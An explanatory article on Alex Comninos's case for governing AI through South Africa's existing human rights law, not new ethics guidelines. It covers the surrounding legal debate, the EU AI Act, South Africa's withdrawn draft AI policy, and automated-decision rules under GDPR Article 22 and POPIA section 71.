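# Alex Comninos on Human Rights Law and the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence

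## Who Alex Comninos is, and the choice between ethics guidelines and human rights law

Alex Comninos is a South African researcher who works on internet policy and human rights. In March 2020 he told a Cape Town audience that South Africa would do better to build on its existing human rights framework than to write ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Why do we need an AI policy in South Africa?*, a short summary published by his employer, Research ICT Africa.

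Governments and companies in many countries faced a version of that choice in the late 2010s, as software that learns from data began to sort job applicants, score borrowers and recognise faces. AI ethics guidelines are published principles, such as fairness or transparency, that are usually not legally binding. International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect and protect rights such as privacy, expression and equality. A country can have both, but people disagree about which should take priority in deciding whether a particular use of AI may go ahead. For a long time ethics often took priority, as the Society for Computers and Law's *Human Rights and Technology* (2023) noted with some regret.

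### Before AI: platforms and cybersecurity

Comninos has a master's degree in international relations from the University of Cape Town. In 2008 and 2009 he was researcher and network coordinator at Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town institute that studies digital policy, and he later returned there. According to the institute's undated profile of him, he studies Africa's readiness to make good use of AI. The profile also lists a good deal of work between his two periods there, for the World Bank and Freedom House among others. He was the South Africa analyst for *Freedom on the Net*, Freedom House's survey of internet freedom, and he assessed the telecoms company MTN for Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores companies on how they treat users' rights. He is a member of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that campaigns for internet access and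 rights.

Two papers that Comninos wrote alone for APC show how he thought about regulation before he turned to AI. The earlier one, *The liability of internet intermediaries in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Uganda* (Comninos, 2012), concerns when a company is legally responsible for what its users post. It counts social networks, search engines, network operators, web hosts and internet cafés as intermediaries. Comninos worried that a company that may have to pay for a user's post has an incentive to remove anything doubtful, and so decides what is lawful in place of a court. Users then lose the protection of a fair procedure, and a government can have its critics silenced without visibly censoring anyone. South Africa had limited this liability by statute in 2002 and Uganda in 2011, while Kenya and Nigeria had no such protection.

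By the time of the later paper, he was a doctoral student in geography at Giessen, in Germany. In *A cyber security agenda for civil society*, Comninos (2013) discussed securitisation, a term from international relations for presenting an issue as a threat grave enough to justify emergency measures. He argued that once officials treat an internet problem as a matter of national security, the bodies that used to handle it can lose control of it, and campaigners and engineers lose their say. In an interview about the paper with APC's Shawna Finnegan, he suggested that before civil society groups accept the security label, they should ask whether other parts of government, or mechanisms unrelated to the internet, already deal with the issue.

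His doubts about AI policy seven years later are similar. He wants to know what the existing rules cover before anyone makes new ones under a new name.

### The works on AI, and whose voice each one carries

The works below date from about 2018 to 2020 and concern the systems of those years, such as credit scoring and biometric identification, not the general-purpose chatbots that came later. Comninos wrote or led most of them with other people, so it matters who wrote each passage.

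- In 2018, Comninos and Konzett, in *FABRICS*, a short book, examined what European data protection law requires when a computer makes a decision about a person. Martin Konzett is an Austrian software architect whose own firm published the book. The two men sign the text jointly.
- GISWatch's *Artificial intelligence for sustainable human development* (2019) is a chapter he wrote with others for a civil society report. It covers the uses and dangers of AI in poorer countries, with most attention to state identity schemes.
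- In November 2019 he co-moderated a session on AI at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting that discusses internet policy but makes no binding rules. Digital Watch's *Best practice forum on IoT, big data, and AI* (2019) names him as a senior researcher at Research ICT Africa and reports the panellists' remarks, with no views of his own.
- The Internet Governance Forum's *Best Practice Forum on Internet of Things, Big Data, Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is the collective report behind that session. He was one of three co-coordinators, and a consultant, Wim Degezelle, edited the text.
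- On 10 March 2020 he spoke on a panel in Cape Town, where the Human Sciences Research Council was launching a series of guides to AI and data. The argument is his own, but most of the wording is that of the Research ICT Africa summary.
- He also produced podcasts for his employer. In one he interviewed Joseph Cannataci, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, about AI. In another, from the 2020 lockdown, he and his colleagues discussed the tracing of people exposed to COVID-19. The episode notes of Research ICT Africa's *The RIA Podcast* (2022) give the topics and not his opinions on them.

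The talk is therefore the best evidence of his own views on AI policy, but there is very little of it. The co-written texts support it on the main point. Comninos and Konzett hold that everyone who builds a system must comply with human rights obligations throughout its life, and the GISWatch chapter calls for human rights principles to guide the people who make AI. The forum report is much weaker evidence. Its disclaimer attributes the content to group discussions and outside contributions, and one practice it carries over from 2018 suggests that industry self-regulation may be the best way to deal with security flaws. This is hard to reconcile with Comninos's complaint in the talk two months later that AI policy tends to be voluntary and led by the private sector.

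### The wave of ethics guidelines

Comninos said that more than a hundred documents on AI ethics, norms and principles already existed, which was quite a recent development. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, with a set of shared tenets. The engineers' association IEEE published a first draft of its *Ethically Aligned Design* that December, and researchers who met at Asilomar in California agreed on 23 principles the following month. Google issued its own principles in June 2018. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission released *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and a month later 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

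Comninos's figure of "over a hundred" is higher than the one in the most commonly cited survey, by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019). *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016, but its search ended in the spring of 2019 and more guidelines kept appearing. By April 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group that kept a running inventory, had counted more than 160. Comninos's figure was therefore fair for March 2020, and if anything cautious.

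Jobin and colleagues also counted the principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Writers also agreed less than these counts indicate, because they used the same word for different things. Under "justice", some asked only that developers reduce bias in their data, while others wanted people to be able to appeal against a decision and obtain redress.

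Companies had produced 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for more than a third, and no African country had issued one. A South African government that followed these documents would have been adopting priorities set by others. AlgorithmWatch found a practical enforcement mechanism in only ten of its roughly 160 entries.

Six months before Comninos's talk, Saslow and Lorenz (2019) showed similar impatience in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*. They argued that the focus on ethical AI was failing to deal with privacy and discrimination, and pointed to cases such as Amazon's recruiting software, which had shown bias against women.

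The two camps overlap more than one would expect from their debate. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 prominent sets of principles in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and found that 23 referred to human rights, although only five used human rights as their framework. The European expert group also derived its guidelines from fundamental rights. However, guidelines generally don't oblige anyone to comply or give anyone else the power to enforce them.

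### How human rights law works

The central treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966 and South Africa ratified in 1998. Article 17 prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy, home or correspondence. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and pass on information. Article 26 guarantees equal protection of the law and prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and religion. None of these articles mentions computers, but lawyers apply them to AI much as they earlier applied them to telephones, by asking how the technology affects people.

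The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) covers discrimination in Article 2 and expression in Article 9, but it has no article on privacy. The African Commission, which oversees the Charter, partly filled that gap in November 2019 with a declaration that recognises privacy and sets conditions for surveillance, but a declaration does not bind states as a treaty does. The Bill of Rights in South Africa's 1996 Constitution is far more useful to a South African with a grievance. It protects equality (section 9), privacy (section 14) and expression (section 16), and the courts enforce it directly.

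A state must not violate these rights, and it must protect people against violations by others, including companies. Under Article 2 of the Covenant, it must also provide an effective remedy to anyone whose rights it has infringed.

Most rights have limits, and much of the practical work is deciding where those limits are. When a state restricts a right, courts and UN bodies generally examine the restriction for legality, necessity and proportionality.

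- Legality requires a public law that is clear enough for people to foresee when officials may act. An internal police memo would fail.
- Necessity requires a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and reason to think that the measure serves it and that a milder one would not do.
- Proportionality compares what the measure achieves with the damage to the right. A measure can work and still cost too much.

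Article 19 explicitly requires restrictions to be set by law and necessary. Article 17 prohibits only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interpreted those words to require necessity and proportionality in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), a case about a Tasmanian law against sex between men. Under section 36 of South Africa's Constitution, a limit on a right must likewise rest on a law of general application and be reasonable and justifiable in an open and democratic society. Judges consider, among other things, how important the purpose is, how far the limit serves it, and whether less restrictive means exist.

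Once a claimant has shown that a measure limits a right, the state has to justify the measure. This matters with AI because the claimant rarely knows how the system works, while the state or its supplier usually does.

Companies fit the scheme badly because they do not sign treaties as states do. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to deal with this. They restate the duty of states to protect people from abuse by companies, set out companies' responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, and call for remedies for victims. In practice, respect means due diligence: a company should find out whom its product could harm, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked, and report on it. But the Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law. In that respect they resemble the ethics guidelines,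 and anyone who prefers human rights law because it is binding has to address this similarity.

Legal scholars regard it as a weakness. Lane argues in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that the law badly needs further clarification, especially on the responsibilities of businesses that develop AI. She also finds that many of the newer AI initiatives have made human rights law more certain, which counts against treating them as a mere distraction from it. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer, judges that hopes of holding technology companies accountable for rights violations remain largely unmet, despite several UN projects. *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, a white paper edited by Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025), calls for a comprehensive new framework under international law. South Africa's Constitution goes further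 than the treaties, because under section 8 the Bill of Rights also binds companies where the nature of the right allows it.

### A city installs face recognition

Suppose a South African city connects the cameras in its central square to software that compares every passing face with a police watchlist. Under the European expert group's guidelines, the city and its supplier should test whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, keep a human in charge of it, tell the public it is in use and document how it works. This is sensible advice, but it is voluntary. If the city ignores it, a resident can complain to the newspapers but can't use the guidelines to force the city to comply.

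Under the Bill of Rights, the same resident can go to court on the ground that the cameras infringe or threaten her privacy. She can add a claim of unfair discrimination if the software misidentifies Black women more often than white men. A group can also sue in the public interest. The city must then name the law that authorises the scheme, and explain what the cameras are for and why a shorter watchlist or ordinary policing would not be enough. If it cannot, the court can declare the scheme unlawful and order the city to stop it.

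Something similar happened in Wales, where Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued the South Wales Police after its cameras had, by his account, scanned his face while he was out shopping and again at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled in his favour. It found that individual officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges rejected his argument that the scanning was disproportionate, because they thought its effect on any one passer-by was slight. The police later resumed using the technology under revised rules.

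## The argument for building on human rights law, and the objections to it

Five months before the Bridges judgment, Comninos spoke at the Bo-Kaap Cultural Hub and urged South Africa to rely on this kind of law. This account of his remarks comes from a summary by his employer, Research ICT Africa, so some of the emphasis may be the employer's rather than his.

Comninos began by saying that South Africa was still struggling with the third industrial revolution, let alone the fourth, a popular label for AI and related technologies. He gave the example of the state power company, which had been cutting power to neighbourhoods in turn, on and off, for more than a decade. Only 53% of South Africans were online, according to his institute's After Access surveys. He accepted that AI raised new problems, but said the old ones remained.

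From that starting point, Comninos argued roughly that South Africa should take a step back before it writes a separate AI policy framework and ethics guidelines. More than a hundred documents on AI ethics, norms and principles already exist, and South Africa has a human rights framework whose norms and principles it could build on and apply to AI. He added that AI-specific policies are often voluntary and led by companies, and that a country busy with them can lose sight of human rights regulation, where it has some capacity and could build more.

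Two of the other panellists worked for bodies that would need the capacity to regulate AI. Varsha Sewlal worked for the Information Regulator, which oversees data protection, and Fadlah Adams for the South African Human Rights Commission. The Regulator could not yet enforce most of the Protection of Personal Information Act, the law it was there to enforce. Parliament had passed the Act in 2013, but the main provisions took effect only in July 2020, and organisations then had another year to comply.

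Comninos spoke of a human rights framework that "we already have", which probably means South Africa's Constitution and the institutions under it. Extending his argument to international human rights law is an interpretation, but a modest one, because section 39 of the Constitution requires courts to consider international law when they interpret the Bill of Rights. The national and international arguments have different weaknesses, however.

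### Allies

Saslow and Lorenz had already made the international argument. They argued that self-regulation through ethical principles is too weak, because the principles are unclear and nobody can enforce them. As an example, they cited a report in The Intercept that Google, after publishing its AI principles, supported start-ups through a venture capital arm, Gradient Ventures, and that some of those start-ups made agreements with the police or the military. An outsider who thought this broke the spirit of the principles had nowhere to complain.

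Saslow and Lorenz also thought AI could follow the same route as the internet. When the internet created new threats to privacy and expression, lawyers applied existing treaties rather than waiting for new ones, and in 2012 the UN Human Rights Council affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline. Saslow and Lorenz also cited *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 American ruling on abortion, as evidence that rights are enforceable. The US Supreme Court overturned it in 2022, so the example now shows that rights law depends on judges, who can change their minds.

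Kate Jones gives the most thorough defence of the position in a 2023 paper for Chatham House, a London policy institute. She notes that every state is party to at least some of the core human rights treaties, and that a breach can be brought before a court or a UN body, or at least examined publicly by other states. No set of ethics guidelines has similar means of accountability. She compares the enthusiasm for AI ethics with that for human rights in the 1940s, when many people supported the idea but nobody had agreed on what it meant. Agreement took years of consultation, drafting and political compromise. Jones sees no evidence that governments would find it easier to agree on AI ethics from scratch, and she thinks today's geopolitical stalemate would probably prevent agreement.

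Jones also quotes Philip Alston, an international lawyer and former UN special rapporteur, as saying that "as long as you are focused on ethics, it's mine against yours". According to Chatham House, Alston objects that ethics has no universal standards, so anyone can define fairness or transparency to suit themselves. Lawyers also disagree about what equality requires, but a court can settle the disagreement and order the losing party to provide a remedy.

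### Objections to the premises

The hundred documents that already existed do not show that South Africa could do without its own. No African country had issued any of the guidelines in the best-known survey, so one could just as well conclude that South Africa should write some. A good reply, though Comninos is not on record as making it, is that South Africans wrote their own Bill of Rights, so a policy that builds on it does not import the priorities of Brussels or Silicon Valley.

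The objection about companies is more serious, because the main international human rights standards for the companies that build most AI are the UN Guiding Principles, which are as voluntary as the ethics guidelines. Jones replies that states must protect people from companies, and that firms face growing pressure from national laws and investors to respect rights. She had high hopes for a European directive that would make large companies check their operations for human rights abuses. The EU adopted it in 2024, but in December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit it to far fewer companies.

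South African law is in a better position here because the Bill of Rights can bind companies directly. Comninos's argument is therefore stronger if "human rights framework" means the national one. Foreign suppliers are still a practical difficulty, since a Cape Town court can more easily stop a local bank from using a scoring system than make an American developer change it.

Ethics also covers conduct that rights do not. Suppose a university marks essays with software that is accurate and makes no more mistakes with one group than another, and lets students appeal to a lecturer. The university has probably not violated anyone's rights. Some lecturers would still think that a student who has spent three weeks on an essay deserves a human reader, and that is a reasonable thing to debate. Jones accepts this sort of point. She considers ethics and human rights complementary, and thinks ethics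 is useful both before regulation and alongside it. But a university can have that debate without a national ethics document, so the objection does only limited damage to Comninos's argument.

Ethics guidelines also overlap with human rights, which makes the contrast he drew less clear. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, puts respect for human rights first among its values. An IEEE standard's first ethical principle is the protection of human rights. Jones would still treat human rights as parallel to ethics, not as part of it, because competing norms leave companies and officials unsure of what the law requires. Treating privacy as one value on a list that includes innovation and efficiency also lets an official sacrifice it for the others without the justification a court would demand.

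The remaining premise, that AI policy distracts from rights regulation, is an empirical claim. The summary gives no evidence for it, but Jones gives some. She finds that software developers rarely involve human rights specialists when they discuss responsible AI, and that governments focused on AI ethics may bring in human rights lawyers only at a late stage, if at all. She also warns that a focus on ethics may reduce the appetite for legislation. But in South Africa the communications ministry leads on AI policy, while the Information Regulator and the Human Rights Commission are separate bodies with their own staff. These bodies compete with the ministry for money and political attention more than for people's time, and a well-designed AI policy could bring them more of both. The premise is plausible, but whether it holds depends heavily on who writes the policy.

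### How far existing rights can stretch

Even if human rights law is enforceable, it may not cover enough of the problems AI raises. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, accepts that the rights to privacy and equality apply to AI. Existing rights fit other problems less well, most clearly transparency. A defendant can demand an explanation as part of a fair hearing, and a journalist can rely on the right to seek information. Outside such settings, Shany finds no general right in international law to know how an automated system works. Manipulation is also poorly covered. Freedom of thought is relevant, but no treaty defines when persuasion by software becomes manipulation.

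His second worry is about enforcement. Human rights bodies mostly wait for an individual victim to complain, but AI systems often do a little harm to many people, who may never find out. The fault may also lie anywhere in a long chain of suppliers, so a victim with a right to a remedy may have nobody to claim it from.

Jones is more optimistic, because courts have adapted old rights to new technology before. In 2021, for instance, the European Court of Human Rights developed new tests for the bulk interception of online communications without a new treaty. Shany is wary of relying too much on judges and expert committees to reinterpret treaties that states wrote for other purposes. Each seems right about a different part of the field. Interpretation has worked fairly well for surveillance, where the people affected can sue the state and judges have decades of cases to draw on. Judges have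 much less to draw on for manipulation, or for explanations from private companies.

Shany proposes an international AI bill of human rights built on seven principles. It would be about as specific as the existing treaties, more precise than a general promise to respect rights but less technical than product regulation. He held four consultations on the idea, with the Pretoria Centre for Human Rights among the partners. Most participants agreed in principle that new norms should complement the existing ones, though some doubted that states would adopt them now.

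Shany recommends starting with "soft law", meaning documents that are not legally binding, so at first his bill would be as voluntary as the guidelines that Comninos complained about. Soft law can lead to binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when the UN adopted it in 1948, and states later turned much of it into treaties. But that took until 1966, and AI will probably develop too quickly for an eighteen-year wait. Shany also reports a concern that would appeal to Comninos, which is that a campaign for new rights may suggest that the current law has a gap, and so weaken people relying on it in the meantime.

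### Strong regulation in 2019, doubts in 2020

Comninos appears to contradict himself. In the 2019 GISWatch chapter, he and his co-authors wrote that all nations must adopt "a strong regulatory framework" over the coming years and decades to prepare for the widespread use of AI in development. The following March, he doubted that South Africa needed a specific AI policy framework.

Most of the conflict disappears if the regulation is general law. In the chapter, the authors do not call for a law specifically about AI. Right after calling for regulation, they discuss data protection law and the capacity to enforce it, and they want researchers and politicians to work "under a human rights framework". In the talk, Comninos objected to AI policies that are voluntary and led by companies. Someone could easily believe both that countries need strong, binding rules and competent regulators, and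 that rules covering every technology will meet much of that need.

Human rights law and general law will not address every harm from AI, at least not if "general law" means data protection, which concerns information about people. The chapter's list of possible harms includes job losses and the carbon emissions from training large language models, and an information regulator can do nothing about either. Labour and environmental law might, but relying on them goes well beyond a human rights framework. Comninos's co-authors may also have wanted more AI-specific regulation than he did.

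### Binding rules for AI since 2020

Policies written for AI were mostly voluntary in March 2020, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people with subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques and cause them significant harm. These bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must meet certain requirements before selling them. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

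The EU's AI Act is the best counterexample to Comninos's premise about voluntary policies. It requires developers to act before a product reaches anyone, whereas a human rights claim usually begins after somebody has suffered harm or at least noticed a threat. But protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's stated aims, so it could also count as an example of building on human rights. Shany is not convinced, because he thinks the Act resembles consumer protection law. He also criticises its exemption for military and national security uses, where some of the worst violations could occur. His claim that the Act is not formulated in the language of rights at all goes a little too far, because Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects them.

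Comninos would probably prefer the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. According to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the convention is the first internationally binding legal text on AI. It requires states to keep the development and use of AI consistent with their existing human rights obligations. The drafters considered adding a detailed list of rights but dropped the idea because agreement seemed politically out of reach, as people involved in the negotiations told Shany.

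Basing the convention on existing obligations had drawbacks. Shany finds the text so open-ended that it gives governments relatively little guidance. It is also weaker on companies than on public authorities, because each state can decide how to deal with the risks from private firms. The convention had not yet entered into force when Shany's paper came out in November 2025.

African institutions have combined the approaches that Comninos presented as alternatives. In February 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights resolved to study AI and other new technologies, and the study followed in 2025. In the same resolution, it asked states to make AI compatible with the African Charter and to work towards a comprehensive legal and ethical framework for governing it. The Commission started from existing rights, as Comninos recommended, but still concluded that Africa needed new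 rules. Neither the resolution nor the study is binding on states.

### South Africa's AI policy

South Africa still had no national AI policy in early December 2026. The Cabinet approved a draft for public comment that March, and the government published it on 10 April. Two weeks later, News24 reported that several of the academic journals it cited did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources and withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the failure had compromised the draft's "integrity and credibility", according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), a report by the government news agency SAnews. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) described the fictitious references as AI hallucinations. The formal withdrawal followed in June.

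The episode is better evidence of careless drafting than of a problem with ethics guidelines. The plan for the new version is more relevant to Comninos's argument. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the Presidency, said that the rework should establish "national standards on the ethical use of AI", according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). Six years after the talk, the government was still describing the task in terms of ethics. The Bill of Rights and the data protection law, which was by then fully in force, applied to AI even without a policy, which supports his claim that the country already had something to build on.

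Van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, reported in October that the redraft should reach the Cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised. The public can comment only after that. In November the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The parliamentary committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. An Act would be binding, which would answer Comninos's complaint about voluntary rules, but it would also be the kind of AI-specific framework that he questioned the need for.

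## Privacy and the right to challenge automated decisions

Data protection law is the part of the human rights framework that deals most directly with computers, and Comninos had studied it in detail before he gave his talk. In *FABRICS*, he and Konzett focused on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), particularly on whether people have a "right to explanation" when an automated decision goes against them. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and, unlike the voluntary guidelines, binds companies. Regulators can fine a company that violates people's rights up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR is not specific to AI, and the same articles cover a neural network and a spreadsheet. The book is therefore a useful test of Comninos's later view that a country can govern AI largely with rules it already has.

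### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment software that works without human intervention.

Article 22 allows automated decisions in three situations:

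- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and sets suitable safeguards. The preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, explain her view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

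In 2018 lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 was a ban or a right that took effect only when someone invoked it. Comninos and Konzett followed the guidelines of the EU's data protection regulators, who read it as a ban with exceptions.

### The disputed right to an explanation

The book derives a "right to explanation" from several provisions of the GDPR, though no article contains those words. Articles 13, 14 and 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and about its likely consequences. Recital 71, part of the preamble, goes further and mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals are not binding by themselves.

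This left room for argument. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that a company had to describe in general how its system worked, but did not have to explain why it had turned down a particular person. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, whose reply Comninos and Konzett cite, thought information was meaningful only if it helped people use their rights.

Comninos and Konzett sort the opinions into two readings, drawing on the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé. Under the "strict" reading, the right applies so narrowly that companies rarely owe an explanation. Few decisions are fully automated, because a human is usually involved at some stage, and few have effects serious enough to count. Under the broad reading, the right covers many more decisions, and companies must make them understandable to the people they affect.

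The authors prefer the broad reading mostly for commercial reasons. A company could try to avoid Article 22 by adding a human to the decision process, collecting consent or writing the decision into a contract. They call this short-sighted, because it "banks on" regulators and courts agreeing with the company's lawyers. If they disagree, the company faces liability and the expense of complying late. A company that designs for the most demanding reading complies whichever reading the courts choose, and also gets software that its own engineers can audit.

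That is sensible advice, but it does not show that the broad reading is correct in law. It is also incomplete, because a company pays for explanations from the first day, while the liability may never arise. A small lender that gets few complaints might rationally take the risk.

### A refused loan under each reading

A bank might buy credit scores from an outside agency. If an applicant's score is below the bank's cut-off, a clerk clicks "refuse" without opening her file.

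On the narrow reading, the clerk made the decision and the agency only supplied a number, so Article 22 does not apply. The applicant can ask both companies what data they hold on her and have mistakes corrected, but neither has to tell her how the score was calculated or reconsider the refusal.

On the broad reading, the bank has made an automated decision despite the clerk's click, because the clerk had no real influence on the outcome. The decision is unlawful unless an exception covers it. The bank will probably rely on the contract exception, which requires it to give the applicant access to someone who can hear her side, explain how her data led to the refusal, and reverse it. The regulators' guidelines support this result, because they discount token human involvement and call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. She may still not get the loan, since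 Article 22 lets her challenge the refusal but doesn't give her a right to credit.

### How the EU's highest court decided

A woman identified in court papers as OQ was in almost the same position. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and pointed out that its customers made the decisions. She complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

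In December 2023, the CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The CJEU judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring agency would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. They also settled the older dispute about Article 22, describing it as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

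The judges treated the agency's score as the decision, so they did not have to decide how much a clerk must do before a bank's own decision stops being automated. A bank that computes its scores in-house could still argue that its clerk does enough, although the Court's concern about companies circumventing Article 22 would count against it. A lender that seriously weighs the score against payslips and other evidence is in a different position, because it may not be drawing strongly on the score. The Court did not find SCHUFA's scoring unlawful. Michalsons, a South African law firm, explains that the Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exception permitted the scoring.

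In the second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. It might tell him how far different data would have changed the result. Sending him the algorithm would not be enough, because he could not be expected to understand it.

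The Court did not accept trade secrecy as a general excuse either. A company that wants to withhold information has to show it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Comninos and Konzett's advice therefore held up well. Companies that had relied on the narrow reading lost the argument about outside scores and most of the argument about explanations. But OQ waited more than five years for a ruling on a complaint that her regulator had rejected, and most people whom a lender turns down will not go to court.

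### Pressure to loosen Article 22

Comninos and Konzett warned companies about regulators and courts, but did not discuss whether lawmakers might later move towards the narrow reading. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The EU's data protection authorities replied that these changes needed clarification, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

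National governments negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU, which is separate from the Council of Europe. Their first draft dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, which EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed in March in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A new draft in April included a milder amendment. The Council of the EU's note on that draft, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes the amendment as keeping the prohibition and the three exceptions. But an accompanying recital would loosen the contract exception by letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

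The loan applicant can currently argue that the bank did not need to leave the decision to a computer, since it employs clerks who could have made it. The recital would greatly weaken that argument. She could still ask for a human review and an explanation, but only after the computer had refused her.

The same note is somewhat relevant to Comninos's preference for general law. The Commission had wanted a separate GDPR article on the use of personal data to develop AI. The April draft left it out, partly because several governments thought an article on one technology did not belong in a law that applies to all technologies.

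None of this is law yet. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl's article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Talks between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl expects Parliament to do so in February.

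### South Africa's section 71

Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act closely resembles Article 22. It prohibits decisions that have legal consequences for a person, or substantially affect them, if the decisions are based solely on automated processing meant to build a profile of that person. Such a profile may cover creditworthiness, among other things.

Section 71 is stricter than the European rule in some respects. It has no exception for consent, so a lender cannot avoid it by having applicants tick a box. It is also clearer about the duty to explain. A company that relies on protective measures under the contract exception must let the person make representations and tell them enough about the underlying logic to do so. A European applicant has to derive this duty from several articles and two judgments.

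Section 71 is weaker than the GDPR in other respects. Its contract exception covers decisions taken "in connection with" a contract, whereas the GDPR requires them to be necessary for one. If the company has given the person what they asked for, it does not need further safeguards. The second exception covers decisions governed by a law or an industry code of conduct that sets out protective measures. Section 71 also does not expressly require a human to review the case, so a company could in theory respond to an applicant's representations by running the same software again.

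The word "solely" also raises the question of whether a decision counts as solely automated when a bank clerk makes it by relying on an automated credit score. South African courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, but section 39 of the Constitution allows them to consider foreign law when they interpret the Bill of Rights, and a judge could find the European Court of Justice's reasoning about the gap in legal protection persuasive.

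South Africans can also use section 62 of the National Credit Act of 2005, which applies however the lender reached its decision. If an applicant asks, the lender must give the dominant reason for a refusal in writing. If the refusal rests on an adverse credit bureau report, the lender must also identify the bureau. This helps Comninos's case, though "your score was too low" may count as a dominant reason and would tell the applicant little.

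Comninos also discussed the Protection of Personal Information Act in a podcast interview with Cannataci, the UN privacy rapporteur, after a seminar at the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC). According to the HSRC's *The right to privacy* (2020), the two also discussed South African surveillance law and the problems that AI creates for privacy. They asked whether privacy is a matter of informational self-determination, meaning a person's control over the use of information about them, and whether people need privacy to exercise other rights. The first question bears directly on the consent exception in Article 22, because someone who must agree to automated scoring to get a loan has limited control over how their information is used.

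Research ICT Africa listed Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, and its modernised version, Convention 108+, with the recording. Convention 108+ includes a right for people to learn the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them.

### Explaining a whole system

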